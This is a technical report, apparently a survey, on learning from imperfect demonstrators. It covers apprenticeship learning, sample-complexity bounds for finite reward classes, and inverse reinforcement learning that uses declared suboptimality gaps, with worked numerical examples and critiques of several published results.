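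v* = max over mixtures ψ of (min over weights w of ⟨w, μ(ψ) − μ_E⟩)

The opponent sees the learner's mixture before choosing the reward, but by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game would be the same if the opponent went first. The learner would then know the reward and could play an optimal policy for it, which earns at least as much as the demonstrator does. So v* is never negative, whoever the demonstrator is.

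When the opponent goes first, the learner's lead is the suboptimality loss of w, so the game value v* is the lowest suboptimality loss of any reward in the class. In the two-menu example, this minimum is 1/3, at w = 1/3. A learner can beat the demonstrator by 1/3 over the two menus under every reward in the class by always taking (0,1) from the first menu, and taking (2,0) from the second with probability 2/3 and (0,1) otherwise. Its expected attribute totals are (4/3, 4/3), while the demonstrator's are (1, 1).

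The worse the class explains the demonstrator, the larger the lead over the demonstrator that the learner can guarantee under every reward in the class. This lead helps only if the true reward is in the class. If the demonstrator is the cook who likes one spoonful of salt, the cook's two choices earn 5 and the learner's earn about 3.3 on average.

Syed and Schapire find the mixture using multiplicative weights. The algorithm starts with equal weights on the features, computes an optimal policy for them, and compares that policy's feature totals with the demonstrator's. It then lowers the weights, most for the features where the policy is furthest ahead, so that the next policy is optimized more for the features where the learner is behind. The final mixture gives every policy found the same probability. Its value is at least the demonstrator's value plus v*, minus ε.

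The number of iterations grows like ln k, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's bound. In the example with 100 features, the number of demonstrations falls from 660,000 to about 60,000. This reduction comes from a better analysis. Because the weights sum to one, the error in a policy's value is at most the largest error in any single feature, and k enters only through a logarithm. Syed and Schapire believe that the same analysis works for the older algorithm.

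A driving simulator experiment compared Abbeel and Ng's method with the game-based learner, using features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced those figures exactly. The game-based learner drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. It could do this because the reward class is built on the assumption that more of each feature is better. If the designer is unsure whether more of a feature is better or worse, and adds a negated copy of every feature, v* becomes zero and the learner goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

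### A class of rewards in place of a class of policies

Joshi and colleagues apply the idea to single-step tasks, such as answering a question. The reward class R is finite and contains the true reward. Each reward in R assigns every answer a number between 0 and 1.

Syed and Schapire's method already covers this case if each candidate reward counts as one feature, which gives |R| features. The learner then needs on the order of log|R|/ε² demonstrations to come within ε of any demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues contribute a simpler algorithm that needs far fewer demonstrations when the demonstrator is good, and they argue that developers of language models make a stronger assumption than they need to.

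Fine-tuning on written answers usually relies on maximum likelihood, which chooses the policy that gives the observed answers the highest probability. The usual theory assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small class Π. Under that assumption, with m demonstrations and probability at least 1 − β, the learner's shortfall is at most 6 ln(2|Π|/β)/m if the demonstrator is optimal, and at most the square root of that otherwise. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95 per cent confidence, the two bounds are about 0.01 and 0.10.

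A small class of policies has to describe how a particular person writes, down to word choice and punctuation, while a class of rewards only has to describe what makes an answer good. Joshi and colleagues prove that, when the demonstrator is optimal, assuming a small reward class is weaker than assuming a small policy class. Any policy class can be turned into a reward class that is no larger by replacing each policy with a reward that gives 1 to every answer the policy might produce and 0 to the rest. A learner whose average reward is close to 1 under the reward built from the demonstrator's policy nearly always gives an answer the demonstrator might have given, and all of those answers are optimal.

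The conversion doesn't work in the other direction. If a single reward accepts three answers to each of ten questions, it has 59,049 (3^10) optimal policies that always give the same answer to the same question, and infinitely many that randomise.

The argument needs an optimal demonstrator. If the demonstrator is wrong a tenth of the time, the demonstrations might include wrong answers, and the constructed reward would accept those too.

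### Where maximum likelihood fails

Joshi and colleagues give two examples in which the reward class has only two members, the demonstrator is always right, and maximum likelihood still fails.

In one of them, every question has the possible answers 0 and 1. One reward accepts only 0 and the other accepts both, so always answering 0 is right under either. The true reward is the strict one, so every demonstration is 0. Suppose the learner maximises likelihood over all policies that are optimal for either reward. It answers 0 on questions in the sample, but its answer to any other question doesn't affect the likelihood, and it can answer 1 there because the lenient reward accepts it. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally likely questions, a policy that fits the data perfectly can therefore be wrong on 99 per cent of questions.

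Using a smaller class of policies, with one for each reward that picks uniformly among the answers it accepts, does not always fix the problem, as the other example shows. In that example, there is one question, and the true reward accepts 101 answers, y and 100 others. A second reward accepts 100 answers, y and 99 that the true reward rejects. The demonstrator always answers y, so a learner that did the same would never be wrong. Maximum likelihood instead chooses the policy for the second reward, because it gives y a probability of 1/100, while the policy for the true reward gives it 1/101. The chosen policy is right only 1 per cent of the time. More data strengthens the preference for this policy, and after 1,000 demonstrations the likelihood favours it by about 21,000 to 1.

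Maximum likelihood fails in both examples because it fits how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers, and the reward class carries no information about that choice. Assuming the wrong kind of noise is a separate problem that doesn't arise here, since the demonstrator makes no mistakes in either example. Joshi and colleagues point to an extreme case in which the class contains only one reward, and every answer is correct under it. The learner can then answer correctly without any data, but no amount of data guarantees that it will match the demonstrator's habits on questions it hasn't seen.

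### Hedging across rewards

Another natural rule is to discard every reward that rejects a demonstrated answer and let the rest vote. In ordinary classification, each mistake by the majority eliminates at least half of the candidates, but when a question can have several correct answers, a mistake may eliminate only a few. Suppose the true reward accepts only answer 1 on every question, and all the others accept answer 0. On each question, a different two of the others reject answer 1, and the rest accept both answers. Answer 0 wins every vote, and each demonstration of answer 1 removes just two rewards. In a class of a million rewards, the majority can make almost 500,000 mistakes.

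Joshi and colleagues' algorithm makes at most 19. Each reward starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer that the largest total weight of rewards accepts. It then sees the demonstrated answer, but never finds out whether its own was right. It changes the weights as follows:

- If a reward rejects the demonstrated answer, its weight becomes zero.
- If a reward accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's, its weight doubles.
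- Otherwise its weight stays the same.

As in Dewasurendra's voting method, the total weight never rises, because the learner's answer has at least as much support as the demonstrated one. The demonstrations never contradict the true reward, so its weight doubles with each of the learner's mistakes and never falls. After M mistakes, the true reward's weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the starting total of |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. For a million rewards, this limit is 19.9.

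A demonstrator who makes mistakes would sooner or later cause this rule to discard the true reward. The general version therefore multiplies each weight by

(1+s)^(gap of the learner's answer) × (1−s)^(gap of the demonstrated answer)

where both gaps are suboptimality gaps under the reward in question, and s is a step size. The total still never rises, by much the same argument. Let Δ_T be the demonstrator's total gap under a given reward. For s up to 1/2, the learner's total regret against the demonstrator under that reward is at most

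2sΔ_T + log₂|R|/s

This holds for every reward in the class, each with its own Δ_T. The best s gives 2√(2Δ_T log₂|R|). Sakaue and colleagues' bound for linear rewards has the same square-root form. With a million rewards in the class and Δ_T = 1,000, the expression is about 400.

To learn from a fixed sample, the algorithm passes through the demonstrations once. It then answers each new question with one of its m successive rules, picked at random as with gradient descent earlier. With high probability its shortfall against the demonstrator is then of order

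√(Δ log|R|/m) + log|R|/m

where Δ is the demonstrator's average gap. The rate improves with the demonstrator because a gap between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its average. A nearly optimal demonstrator has small gaps, so they add little sampling noise.

To benefit from a small Δ, the learner has to know an upper limit on it, because the right step size depends on that limit. Setting the limit to 1 is always safe but gives the slow rate for every demonstrator.

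The algorithm also needs to store and update a weight for every reward. This is feasible for a million rewards, but not for the up to 2^(32N) rewards that a network with N 32-bit parameters can represent. For a reward network with a million such parameters, an optimal demonstrator and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 2.2 billion demonstrations, before constant factors. Dewasurendra's voting method extends the approach to infinite classes. Joshi and colleagues' learner is improper, and they leave open whether a proper learner can succeed with log|R| demonstrations.

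### What imperfection costs

Turned around, the rate says that a learner needs on the order of

log|R|/ε + Δ log|R|/ε²

demonstrations to come within ε of the demonstrator. Take a million rewards and ε = 0.01, with natural logarithms, and ignore constants and the terms for confidence. An optimal demonstrator then requires about 1,400 demonstrations, one with Δ = 0.1 about 15,000, and an arbitrary one, with Δ = 1, about 140,000. These figures are useful for comparison but not for planning. With Joshi and colleagues' constants, 95 per cent confidence and logarithms to base 2, the 1,400 becomes about 38,000.

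Chakraborty and Ma show that the extra demonstrations are mostly unavoidable. Their simplest example has one question and two answers, a and b. Only one answer is correct, and the learner doesn't know which. The demonstrator gives the correct answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε. A learner that guesses earns 1/2, which is 2ε less than the demonstrator. To come within ε, it has to work out which answer the demonstrator favours.

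After m demonstrations, the count for the favoured answer exceeds m/2 by 2εm on average, while chance moves it by about √m/2. The average lead is larger than the chance variation only when m exceeds 1/(16ε²), so the number of demonstrations needed grows like 1/ε². If ε is 0.01, the demonstrator is right 52 per cent of the time, and a learner needs about 1,700 demonstrations to identify the favoured answer with 95 per cent confidence.

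The factor of Δ comes from making the hard question rarer. Suppose it appears in a fraction Δ of the demonstrations, and the learner already has the answers to all the other questions. To keep the same amount of reward at stake, the demonstrator's bias on the hard question must be 2ε/Δ. Detecting that bias takes on the order of Δ²/ε² demonstrations of the hard question, or Δ/ε² demonstrations in total.

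For a class of N rewards, Chakraborty and Ma prove that some classes require at least a constant times

log N/ε + (Δ/ε²) · log(1 + Nε²/(Δ+ε)²)

demonstrations, again leaving out the terms for confidence. The second logarithm is smaller than log N because the learner doesn't have to identify the true reward. In their construction, one policy can do well enough under as many as Δ²/(4ε²) of the rewards, so it is enough to narrow the truth down to a list of that length. With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the list can hold 2,500 rewards.

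The two bounds match up to a constant if N, the number of rewards in the class, is at least (1 + Δ/ε)⁴. For smaller classes, a gap remains. The table uses ε = 0.01 and a million rewards, and leaves out constants and confidence terms. A million rewards is enough when Δ is 0.1, which requires about 15,000, but not when Δ is 1, which requires about 104 million.

| Δ | One answer, enough | One answer, at least | Two answers, enough |
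|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 140,000 | 47,000 | 2,000 |

If the learner must, with high probability, match the demonstrator under every reward at once, the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor. Chakraborty and Ma prove that this can require on the order of Δ log N/ε² demonstrations whenever ε is at most Δ/256, where Δ is now the demonstrator's largest average gap under any reward in the class.

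### Why two answers are easier than one

The last column of the table is for a learner that may give two answers and earns the reward of the better one. In the two-answer example it gives both a and b, so it is always right and needs no demonstrations. Chakraborty and Ma prove that something similar holds in general. A learner that gives k answers, for any k from 2 upwards, falls short of the demonstrator's single answer by at most

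3 ln|R|/(m ln k) + (3 ln(1/β) + 1)/m

with probability 1 − β. The demonstrator's quality doesn't appear in this bound, and the learner doesn't need to know it. For a million rewards, ε = 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, two answers need about 7,000 demonstrations and ten answers about 2,800, with all constants included. The table's 2,000 for an optimal demonstrator exceeds the 1,400 for one answer only because it leaves constants out. A learner with two answers can always give the same one twice.

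The reason is how far the weights can move. When each reward only accepts or rejects answers, the learner first picks the answer accepted by rewards with the largest total weight, then the one that adds the most weight from rewards that accept none of its earlier picks, and so on. A round is a loss for a reward if the reward accepts only the demonstrator's answer, and a win if it accepts at least one of the learner's answers but not the demonstrator's.

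The demonstrator's answer was available at each of the k picks, so each pick added at least as much new weight as that answer would have. The rewards with a win in a given round therefore have at least k times the total weight of those with a loss. This lets the algorithm multiply a reward's weight by 1 + k/4 after a loss and by 3/4 after a win without raising the total weight.

With two answers, a loss multiplies a reward's weight by 1.5 and a win multiplies it by 0.75. Together they multiply it by 1.125, so a win does not fully cancel a loss. A reward with L losses and W wins therefore has a weight of at least 1.5^(L−W). Since the total weight never exceeds |R|, L − W is at most log|R|/log 1.5. For a million rewards, this limit is 34, however long the learner runs and however bad the demonstrator is.

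When the learner gives one answer, the rewards under which it wins are guaranteed only as much weight as those under which it loses. The factors must then be roughly 1 + s and 1 − s, whose product is below 1. A long run of alternating losses and wins therefore drives the true reward's weight towards zero, and a tiny weight barely limits later losses. An imperfect demonstrator can produce such runs, but an optimal one cannot, because it never gives the learner a win.

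For rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm splits each reward into yes-or-no tests, such as whether an answer earns at least 0.1 or at least 0.2, and keeps a weight for each test.

Giving more answers also reduces the dependence on the size of the class, from log|R| to log|R|/log k. Joshi and colleagues proved this for optimal demonstrators, and Chakraborty and Ma extend the result to all demonstrators. This reduction can disappear if the learner must match the demonstrator under every reward at once and ε is much smaller than 1/k, but the number of demonstrations still grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

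All of this assumes that someone can recognise the best of the answers. That is reasonable when the answers are computer programs with a full set of tests, or proofs that software can check. But if a user picks one of the two answers at random in the example above, the learner again earns 1/2, which is 2ε less than the demonstrator. Chakraborty and Ma leave the case of an imperfect checker open.

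### A true reward just outside the class

The results for finite classes assume that the true reward is in the class. The following derivation, which is original to this report, relaxes that assumption. Suppose some reward u in the class differs from the true reward r by at most η on every question and answer. The learner's guarantee applies to u, and translating it to r changes two things.

Replacing u with r changes the demonstrator's value and the learner's value by at most η each, so the learner's shortfall under r is at most 2η more than its shortfall under u, as with gradient descent.

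The rate also depends on the demonstrator's average gap under u, which may be larger than Δ, their gap under r. By the earlier bound on the nearest member's suboptimality loss, it is at most Δ + 2η. Up to constants on the first two terms, the shortfall against the demonstrator under the true reward is therefore at most

√((Δ+2η) log|R|/m) + log|R|/m + 2η

provided the learner sets its step size for a gap of Δ + 2η.

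Suppose the demonstrator is optimal, the class contains a million rewards, and η = 0.002. If the learner must come within 0.01 of the demonstrator, subtracting 2η leaves 0.006 for learning error, and the demonstrator's gap under u may be as large as 0.004. Ignoring constants as before, the number of demonstrations needed rises from 1,400 to about 3,800. If η is 0.005, 2η takes up the entire 0.01, and the bound gives no guarantee however many demonstrations the learner sees.

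The 2η is unavoidable for this learner. Suppose there is one question, and the true reward assigns 1/2 + η to answer a and 1/2 − η to answer b. The demonstrator always answers a. The class contains a single reward, which assigns 1/2 to a and slightly more to b. The learner therefore always answers b and loses 2η each time.

Earlier guarantees contain similar terms. Abbeel and Ng note that their learner's loss grows in proportion to the largest error in the reward. Syed and Schapire's bound includes 2η/(1−γ), where η is now the error per step. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 per step can add up to a loss of 0.2 over the whole task. Neither bound depends on Δ, so the misfit has no second effect. The same is true for a learner that gives two or more answers. Replacing r with u also changes the value of its best answer by at most η, so its guarantee weakens by 2η and the number of demonstrations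 stays the same.

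## What do near-optimal demonstrators reveal about the reward in sequential tasks?

A learner can match a demonstrator's value without identifying the reward, but it needs the reward if the task changes. Suboptimal demonstrators still provide information about the reward if the observer has an upper bound on how suboptimal they are. For demonstrator k, this bound is called the declared gap, b_k.

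### Turning gaps into linear constraints

Let d_k be demonstrator k's occupancy measure, scaled to sum to one. Each entry is the discounted share of time the demonstrator spends on one state-action pair, and ⟨r, d_k⟩ is the demonstrator's value under reward r.

The gap also depends on the best achievable value, which is itself the answer to an optimisation problem. To bring it into a set of linear constraints, give each state s a number v(s) that satisfies

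v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') for every state s and action a

where P(s'|s,a) is the probability of moving to s'. If p(s) is the probability of starting in s, no policy can earn more than (1−γ) Σ p(s) v(s), and the lowest such total equals the best achievable value. A reward therefore respects the declared gaps exactly when some v satisfies these inequalities and

(1−γ) Σ p(s) v(s) − ⟨r, d_k⟩ ≤ b_k for every demonstrator k

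All the demonstrators share the same v, because the best achievable value depends on the reward and not on who is acting. The constraints are linear in r and v, so a linear program can search the feasible reward set. On a grid of 400 squares with five actions, the program has 2,000 rewards and 400 state values as variables, with 2,000 inequalities for v and one more for each demonstrator.

### One optimal expert and several worse ones

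Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who sees an optimal expert and some weaker ones. They measure each weaker expert's gap from the optimal one in total discounted reward, and require the declared gap to hold from every starting state. Each reward is between 0 and 1, so the largest possible gap is 1/(1−γ).

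In the smallest example, the optimal expert takes action A1 in the only state with a choice, the weaker expert takes A2, and both actions lead to the same state. The optimal expert's choice implies that r(A1) ≥ r(A2). If the weaker expert is declared to be within 0.5 of optimal, then r(A1) − r(A2) ≤ 0.5. The first condition leaves half of the square of possible reward pairs, and the second reduces that to three-eighths of the square.

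The general result has the same form. For each action the optimal expert never takes, define its loss as the return lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. A weaker expert's gap is the discounted sum of the losses of the actions they take, so the declared gap caps that sum. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the loss of that action is at most b_k. So when a good expert acts differently from the optimal one, we learn that the difference has little effect on the return. We learn nothing more from an expert who acts the same as the optimal one, or about the loss of actions that no expert takes.

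Poiani and colleagues also consider experts whose gap the observer knows exactly from every state. This knowledge can determine the losses completely, but if such an expert has a positive gap and agrees with the optimal expert in even one state, no reward fits.

The paper derives the observer's declared gaps from knowledge about the expert, such as the discount factor the expert plans with. When γ = 0.9, the largest possible gap is 10. An expert who plans for the same reward with a discount factor of 0.89 has a gap of at most 1.8. If the expert's discount factor is 0.8, the bound is 10, so it rules out nothing.

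The paper's third formula is wrong as printed. It bounds the gap between the optimal and expert returns by e/(1−γ) when the expert's action probabilities differ from the optimal ones by at most e in total in each state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a machine pays 1 per step. The expert presses the wrong button one time in twenty, which permanently breaks the machine after that step's payment. Then e is 0.1 and the formula gives a bound of 1, but the optimal policy earns a discounted total of 10 and the expert about 6.9, a gap of about 3.1. The formula leaves out the lasting effect of a wrong action. A correct bound is e/(2(1−γ)²), which is 5 here. An observer who used the printed formula in this example would exclude the true reward.

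Extra experts shrink the feasible set, but they do not make it easier to estimate. Poiani and colleagues let the learner query any state-action pair and see a random next state and one action from each expert. With S states and A actions, estimating the set to within ε with probability 1 − β can take on the order of

SA(S + ln(1/β)) / (ε²(1−γ)²)

queries, the same as with the optimal expert alone. For 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and 90 per cent confidence, that is about 2.5 million before constants. Experts who take some actions only rarely can raise the number further, because the learner has to estimate those rare probabilities. Sampling every pair equally often is optimal up to logarithms if each declared gap is no larger than the smallest probability with which a weaker expert takes any action they use.

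A standard forest-management problem with 10 states and 2 actions illustrates the shrinkage. The weaker experts were the successive policies that a planning algorithm produced before reaching the optimum. Their gaps reduced the largest possible loss to well below 10 for many state-action pairs, and estimates from samples were almost identical. The experimenters computed the declared gaps from the true reward, which a real observer could not do.

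### What a declared gap of 0.1 means

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the requirement for an optimal expert. They keep every reward that satisfies all the demonstrators' declared suboptimality gaps, and ask how well this set identifies the rewards that make some unseen ideal policy optimal.

Requiring rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one over all state-action pairs fixes their scale, but it also makes a declared gap much looser than it looks. A policy's gap can't exceed the reward's largest entry, so a declared gap of 0.1 can exclude only rewards that assign more than 0.1 to some state-action pair.

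If a task has 2,000 state-action pairs and the true reward is spread evenly over 20 of them, each of those 20 is worth 0.05. A best policy that spends all its time on them earns 0.05. A demonstrator who earns 10 per cent less has a gap of 0.005, so declaring a gap of 0.1 would be twenty times too loose. Multiplying a gap in Poiani and colleagues' units by 1−γ and dividing by the sum of all the rewards converts it to the units used here.

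The normalisation also allows the constant reward. Because occupancies sum to one, mixing any reward with the constant one leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but shrinks every gap. If a reward makes some demonstrator's gap five times too large, a mixture of one-fifth that reward and four-fifths the constant one satisfies the constraint. So unless some declared gap is exactly zero, every possible reward has a mixture in the feasible set with the same optimal policies. The constraints limit how strongly a reward can favour other policies over the demonstrators', but not which policies it favours.

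### When another demonstrator helps

Adding a demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set can only shrink or stay the same. Kim and colleagues show that it shrinks if and only if some reward already in it gives the new demonstrator a larger gap than declared. Finding the largest such gap is hard in general, because the obvious method solves one linear program for each deterministic policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

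They also give a simpler test that is sufficient but not necessary. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's declared gap is below α/Z, where Z is the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. This is because every earlier demonstrator is optimal under the reward that gives 1/Z to each of those Z pairs and 0 to the rest, while the new one falls short by α/Z.

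With 100 visited pairs and α = 0.3, the declared gap must be below 0.003. The best policy earns only 0.01 under this reward, so this bound is less strict than it sounds. The new demonstrator has to be within 30 per cent of the best while spending 30 per cent of the time on new pairs.

### Two recovery bounds

Let d* be the ideal policy's occupancy measure. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by the largest gap that d* has under any reward in the feasible set. We call this gap the mismatch.

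Their first bound applies when the demonstrators are close to ideal:

mismatch ≤ minimum of (‖d − d*‖₁ + b) over all mixtures of the demonstrators

Here d is the mixture's occupancy measure, b is the average of the declared gaps under the same weights, and ‖d − d*‖₁ sums the absolute differences over all pairs. A mixture's gap is the weighted average of its members' gaps, so it is at most b under every feasible reward. Replacing d with d* then changes the value by at most ‖d − d*‖₁, because no reward exceeds 1. The bound also holds with half that distance, because the signed differences sum to zero.

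For example, a demonstrator who departs from ideal behaviour 2 per cent of the time is at a distance of 0.04 from it. With a declared gap of 0.01, the mismatch is at most 0.05, or 0.03 with the halved distance. Mixing demonstrators helps only if their errors offset each other, as when one visits a state too often and another too rarely.

The second bound needs no demonstrator close to ideal. It rests on an identity:

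gap of d_k under r = gap of d* under r + ⟨r, d* − d_k⟩

Demonstrator k rules out r if the left-hand side exceeds b_k. Suppose that, under r, the ideal policy falls more than τ short of the best. Then r is ruled out if the ideal policy also beats some demonstrator k by at least b_k − τ under r. If every such reward is ruled out this way, the mismatch is at most τ. Different demonstrators can rule out different rewards, so coverage can substitute for demonstrator quality.

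Here is an example of my-own-route behaviour in which closeness fails and coverage works.

A traveller starts at a junction five steps from place A and five steps from place B by the quickest routes, and stays at whichever place it reaches. The reward class puts a weight w on being at A and 1−w on being at B. The true weight is w = 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The ideal policy earns 0.95⁵, or about 0.774. The demonstrator reaches A by a separate ten-step route and earns about 0.599, so the true gap is about 0.175. The observer declares a gap of 0.18.

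The two routes share no state-action pairs, so the distance between the occupancy measures is 0.80. This makes the first bound 0.98, which is useless because no gap in this task can exceed 0.774. The second argument gives a mismatch of at most 0.18, because the ideal policy does at least as well as the demonstrator for every w. The exact value is 0.10, because the declared gap rules out every weight below about 0.43.

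Kim and colleagues state their coverage theorem with a stricter condition. It requires ⟨r − r', d* − d_k⟩ > 0 for some reference reward r' under which d* is optimal and demonstrator k's gap lies between b_k − τ and b_k. No reward placed entirely on a pair that the ideal policy avoids can meet this condition, so the published theorem requires τ to be at least the largest share of time that any policy could spend on such a pair. The identity above gives the same conclusion without the reference reward. Kim and colleagues also show that a finite number of demonstrators is enough if suitable ones exist for every reward that must be ruled out.

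If every declared gap is positive, the diluted rewards prevent either bound from bringing the mismatch to zero, unless the ideal policy is optimal under every reward. A small mismatch means that the ideal policy does well under the learned reward. It does not guarantee that a policy trained on the learned reward does well under the true one, since a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal, also has a mismatch of zero.

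### Choosing one reward from the set

A learner that has to act needs a single reward, and it should not pick a constant one. Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that maximises the demonstrators' average lead over a baseline policy known to be much worse, such as acting at random. A constant reward gives a lead of zero, so the learner avoids it whenever another feasible reward gives a positive lead.

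They also propose two extra constraints. The first tightens the inequality for v(s) by a margin on every state-action pair that no demonstrator visited, which makes unfamiliar behaviour look worse. Under any reward that satisfies this constraint, a policy's gap is at least the margin times the share of time the policy spends on those pairs, minus the smallest declared gap. The constant reward remains feasible if the margin is no larger than the smallest declared gap.

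The second constraint uses known differences between demonstrators. If the observer knows that one demonstrator beats another by at least 0.02, the constant reward is no longer feasible. These differences add up, so if the second demonstrator also beats a third by 0.03, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.05.

### The grid-world experiment

The main experiment uses a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move the traveller elsewhere. The optimal policy takes every portal into account. In the first case, demonstrator k knows portals 1 to k, so quality improves until the twentieth demonstrator is optimal. In the second, demonstrator k knows only portal k, so each new demonstrator adds coverage of another portal but isn't much better than the earlier ones. Where a demonstrator doesn't know a portal, they take the best route that ignores portals.

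The learner received 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator, with γ = 0.95 and a declared gap of 0.1 for each. The comparison method, maximum entropy, assumes that demonstrators choose better actions exponentially more often and fits the reward by maximum likelihood. The table gives the ideal policy's average gap under the learned reward over 20 random maps, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 | Feasible set, 20 | Maximum entropy, 1 | Maximum entropy, 20 |
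|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality improves | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Only coverage grows | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The improvement in the second row is more interesting because no demonstrator there is close to ideal. Kim and colleagues attribute it to their coverage theorem, but the theorem's published condition cannot explain a figure of 0.043. Using a portal action on an ordinary square leaves the traveller in place, so under some policy the traveller could walk to a central square and spend about 60 per cent of the discounted time on that action. The ideal policy never does this, so the theorem requires τ to be at least 0.6.

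The selection rule must also contribute to the result. Under a reward with about a sixth of its weight on that portal action and the rest spread evenly, every demonstrator and the ideal policy have a gap of about 0.1, so this reward stays in the feasible set however many demonstrators the learner sees. The mismatch of the whole set is at least 0.1, and the lower figures in the table describe only the reward the learner selected.

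The score is also incomplete, because the constant reward would get zero, the best possible score. A fuller test would be to train a policy on the learned reward and measure how well that policy performs under the true reward.

The declared gap of 0.1 may not have been correct either, as the paper does not report the demonstrators' true gaps. Cutting trajectories off at 40 steps discards 0.95⁴⁰, or 13 per cent, of the discounted time. If travellers stay at the goal once they arrive, a reward placed entirely on the goal would make even a perfect demonstrator appear to fall 0.13 short, which is more than the declared gap.

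### The language-model experiment

The second experiment tests a version of the method that replaces the table of rewards with a neural network and the constraints with penalties. Each task is an arithmetic question that takes one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knows one tool and writes "unknown" in place of the others. The baseline writes "unknown" every time.

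Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on 2,000 tasks to score responses. Over ten runs on 200 new tasks, it scored a fully correct response above one with a single wrong tool name 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32 per cent, worse than guessing. Kim and colleagues also prove that likelihood and ranking methods can keep a fixed error on data for which the paper's first bound is arbitrarily small.

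The demonstrators either name the right tool or write "unknown", so the training data contain no examples of a real tool in the wrong place. The test therefore requires some generalisation. But it compares pairs of prepared responses, and does not show how a model trained on the learned scores would answer. The declared gap was again 0.1, but this version does not require rewards to sum to one, so the number has a different meaning.

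### When no reward fits the declared gaps

Kim and colleagues assume that the declared gaps do not exclude the rewards they want to recover, but the proofs of their two recovery bounds do not use this assumption. If the declared gaps are too small, the bounds still hold for the rewards that remain in the set, but the true reward may not be among them.

With all normalised rewards allowed, the set is never empty, because the constant reward always fits. An observer who declares impossible gaps therefore gets no warning. A narrower class that excludes constant rewards can be empty, and that at least reveals a problem. The following program, an original construction that does not come from a published paper, measures how large the problem is. For a class C defined by linear constraints, choose r, v and a number z to

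minimise z, subject to

- r is in C and z ≥ 0
- v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') for every state s and action a
- (1−γ) Σ p(s) v(s) − ⟨r, d_k⟩ ≤ b_k + z for every demonstrator k

The optimal value z* is the smallest amount that, when added to every declared gap, lets some reward in the class fit. It is zero exactly when the original set is not empty. The program is linear, and it has a solution if C is bounded and not empty, because a large enough z satisfies every gap constraint.

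If the true reward is in the class, at least one demonstrator's true gap exceeds the declared one by z* or more. If the true reward is outside the class but within η of some member on every state-action pair, moving to that member changes each gap by at most 2η. Therefore

z* ≤ largest amount by which a declared gap is too small + 2η

If the observer is certain of the declared gaps, the class must be wrong by at least z*/2. If the observer is certain of the class, some declared gap is too small by at least z*.

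The first recovery bound also extends to the reward that the program returns. Each demonstrator's gap under this reward is at most b_k + z*, so the ideal policy's gap under it is at most the original bound plus z*.

The program does not guarantee that the enlarged set contains the true reward. The traveller example shows this if we add a second demonstrator who takes ten steps to reach B. The observer declares a gap of 0.05 for each demonstrator, and no weight fits both. The smallest increase in the declared gaps that allows a fit is about 0.04, and the enlarged set then contains only w = 1/2, where both demonstrators have a gap of 0.0875. If the true weight is 1, the first demonstrator's gap is 0.175 and the second's is 0.774, so the declared gaps were too small by 0.125 and 0.724, but the program raises each by only about 0.04. A learner that acts on w = 1/2 is indifferent between A and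 B, and it gets no reward if it goes to B.

Adding more demonstrators who go to A would not help, because z* depends only on the largest excess. Giving each demonstrator a separate increase and minimising the total is also a linear program, but here it returns the same weight. Raising w above 1/2 increases the reward at A, which widens the gap for everyone who gets there slowly and for the demonstrator who goes to B.

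A class that is too narrow can produce the same answer. Suppose a single demonstrator cares only about being at a third place, C, and takes the quickest route there. The observer correctly declares a gap of zero, but the class has no reward for being at C, so the program returns w = 1/2 with an increase of 0.387. Raising the declared gap by that amount would make the data fit, but the class would still lack the reward that explains the demonstrator's behavior.

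To keep the true reward in the set, the observer needs outside knowledge of how wrong the declared gaps could be. Suppose no gap is too small by more than u. If the true reward belongs to the class, adding u to every gap keeps it in the set. If the true reward is outside the class, adding u + 2η keeps the nearest member. The observer can then use the program to check these assumptions, because at least one of them is false if z* is above u + 2η.

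Often the observer has no declared gaps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) estimates each demonstrator's skill together with the reward, using a probabilistic model of the demonstrators' errors. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose gaps and tightening them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. If the observer tightens one common gap until the set is almost empty, the result is close to that of the program above with every b_k set to zero. That program selects the reward under which the worst demonstrator is closest to optimal, which in the traveller example is again w = 1/2.

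## What goes wrong when errors are modelled as noise and the model is wrong?

If no gaps have been declared, the learner can instead assign a probability to every mistake. The usual assumption is that the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value, so mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. Contradictory demonstrations then no longer rule out every reward, and finding the reward that fits them best becomes a standard statistical problem. But the assumption about mistakes can be wrong too, and the learner may then infer a reward that predicts the demonstrator perfectly even though it ranks the actions backwards.

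### Two models of noise

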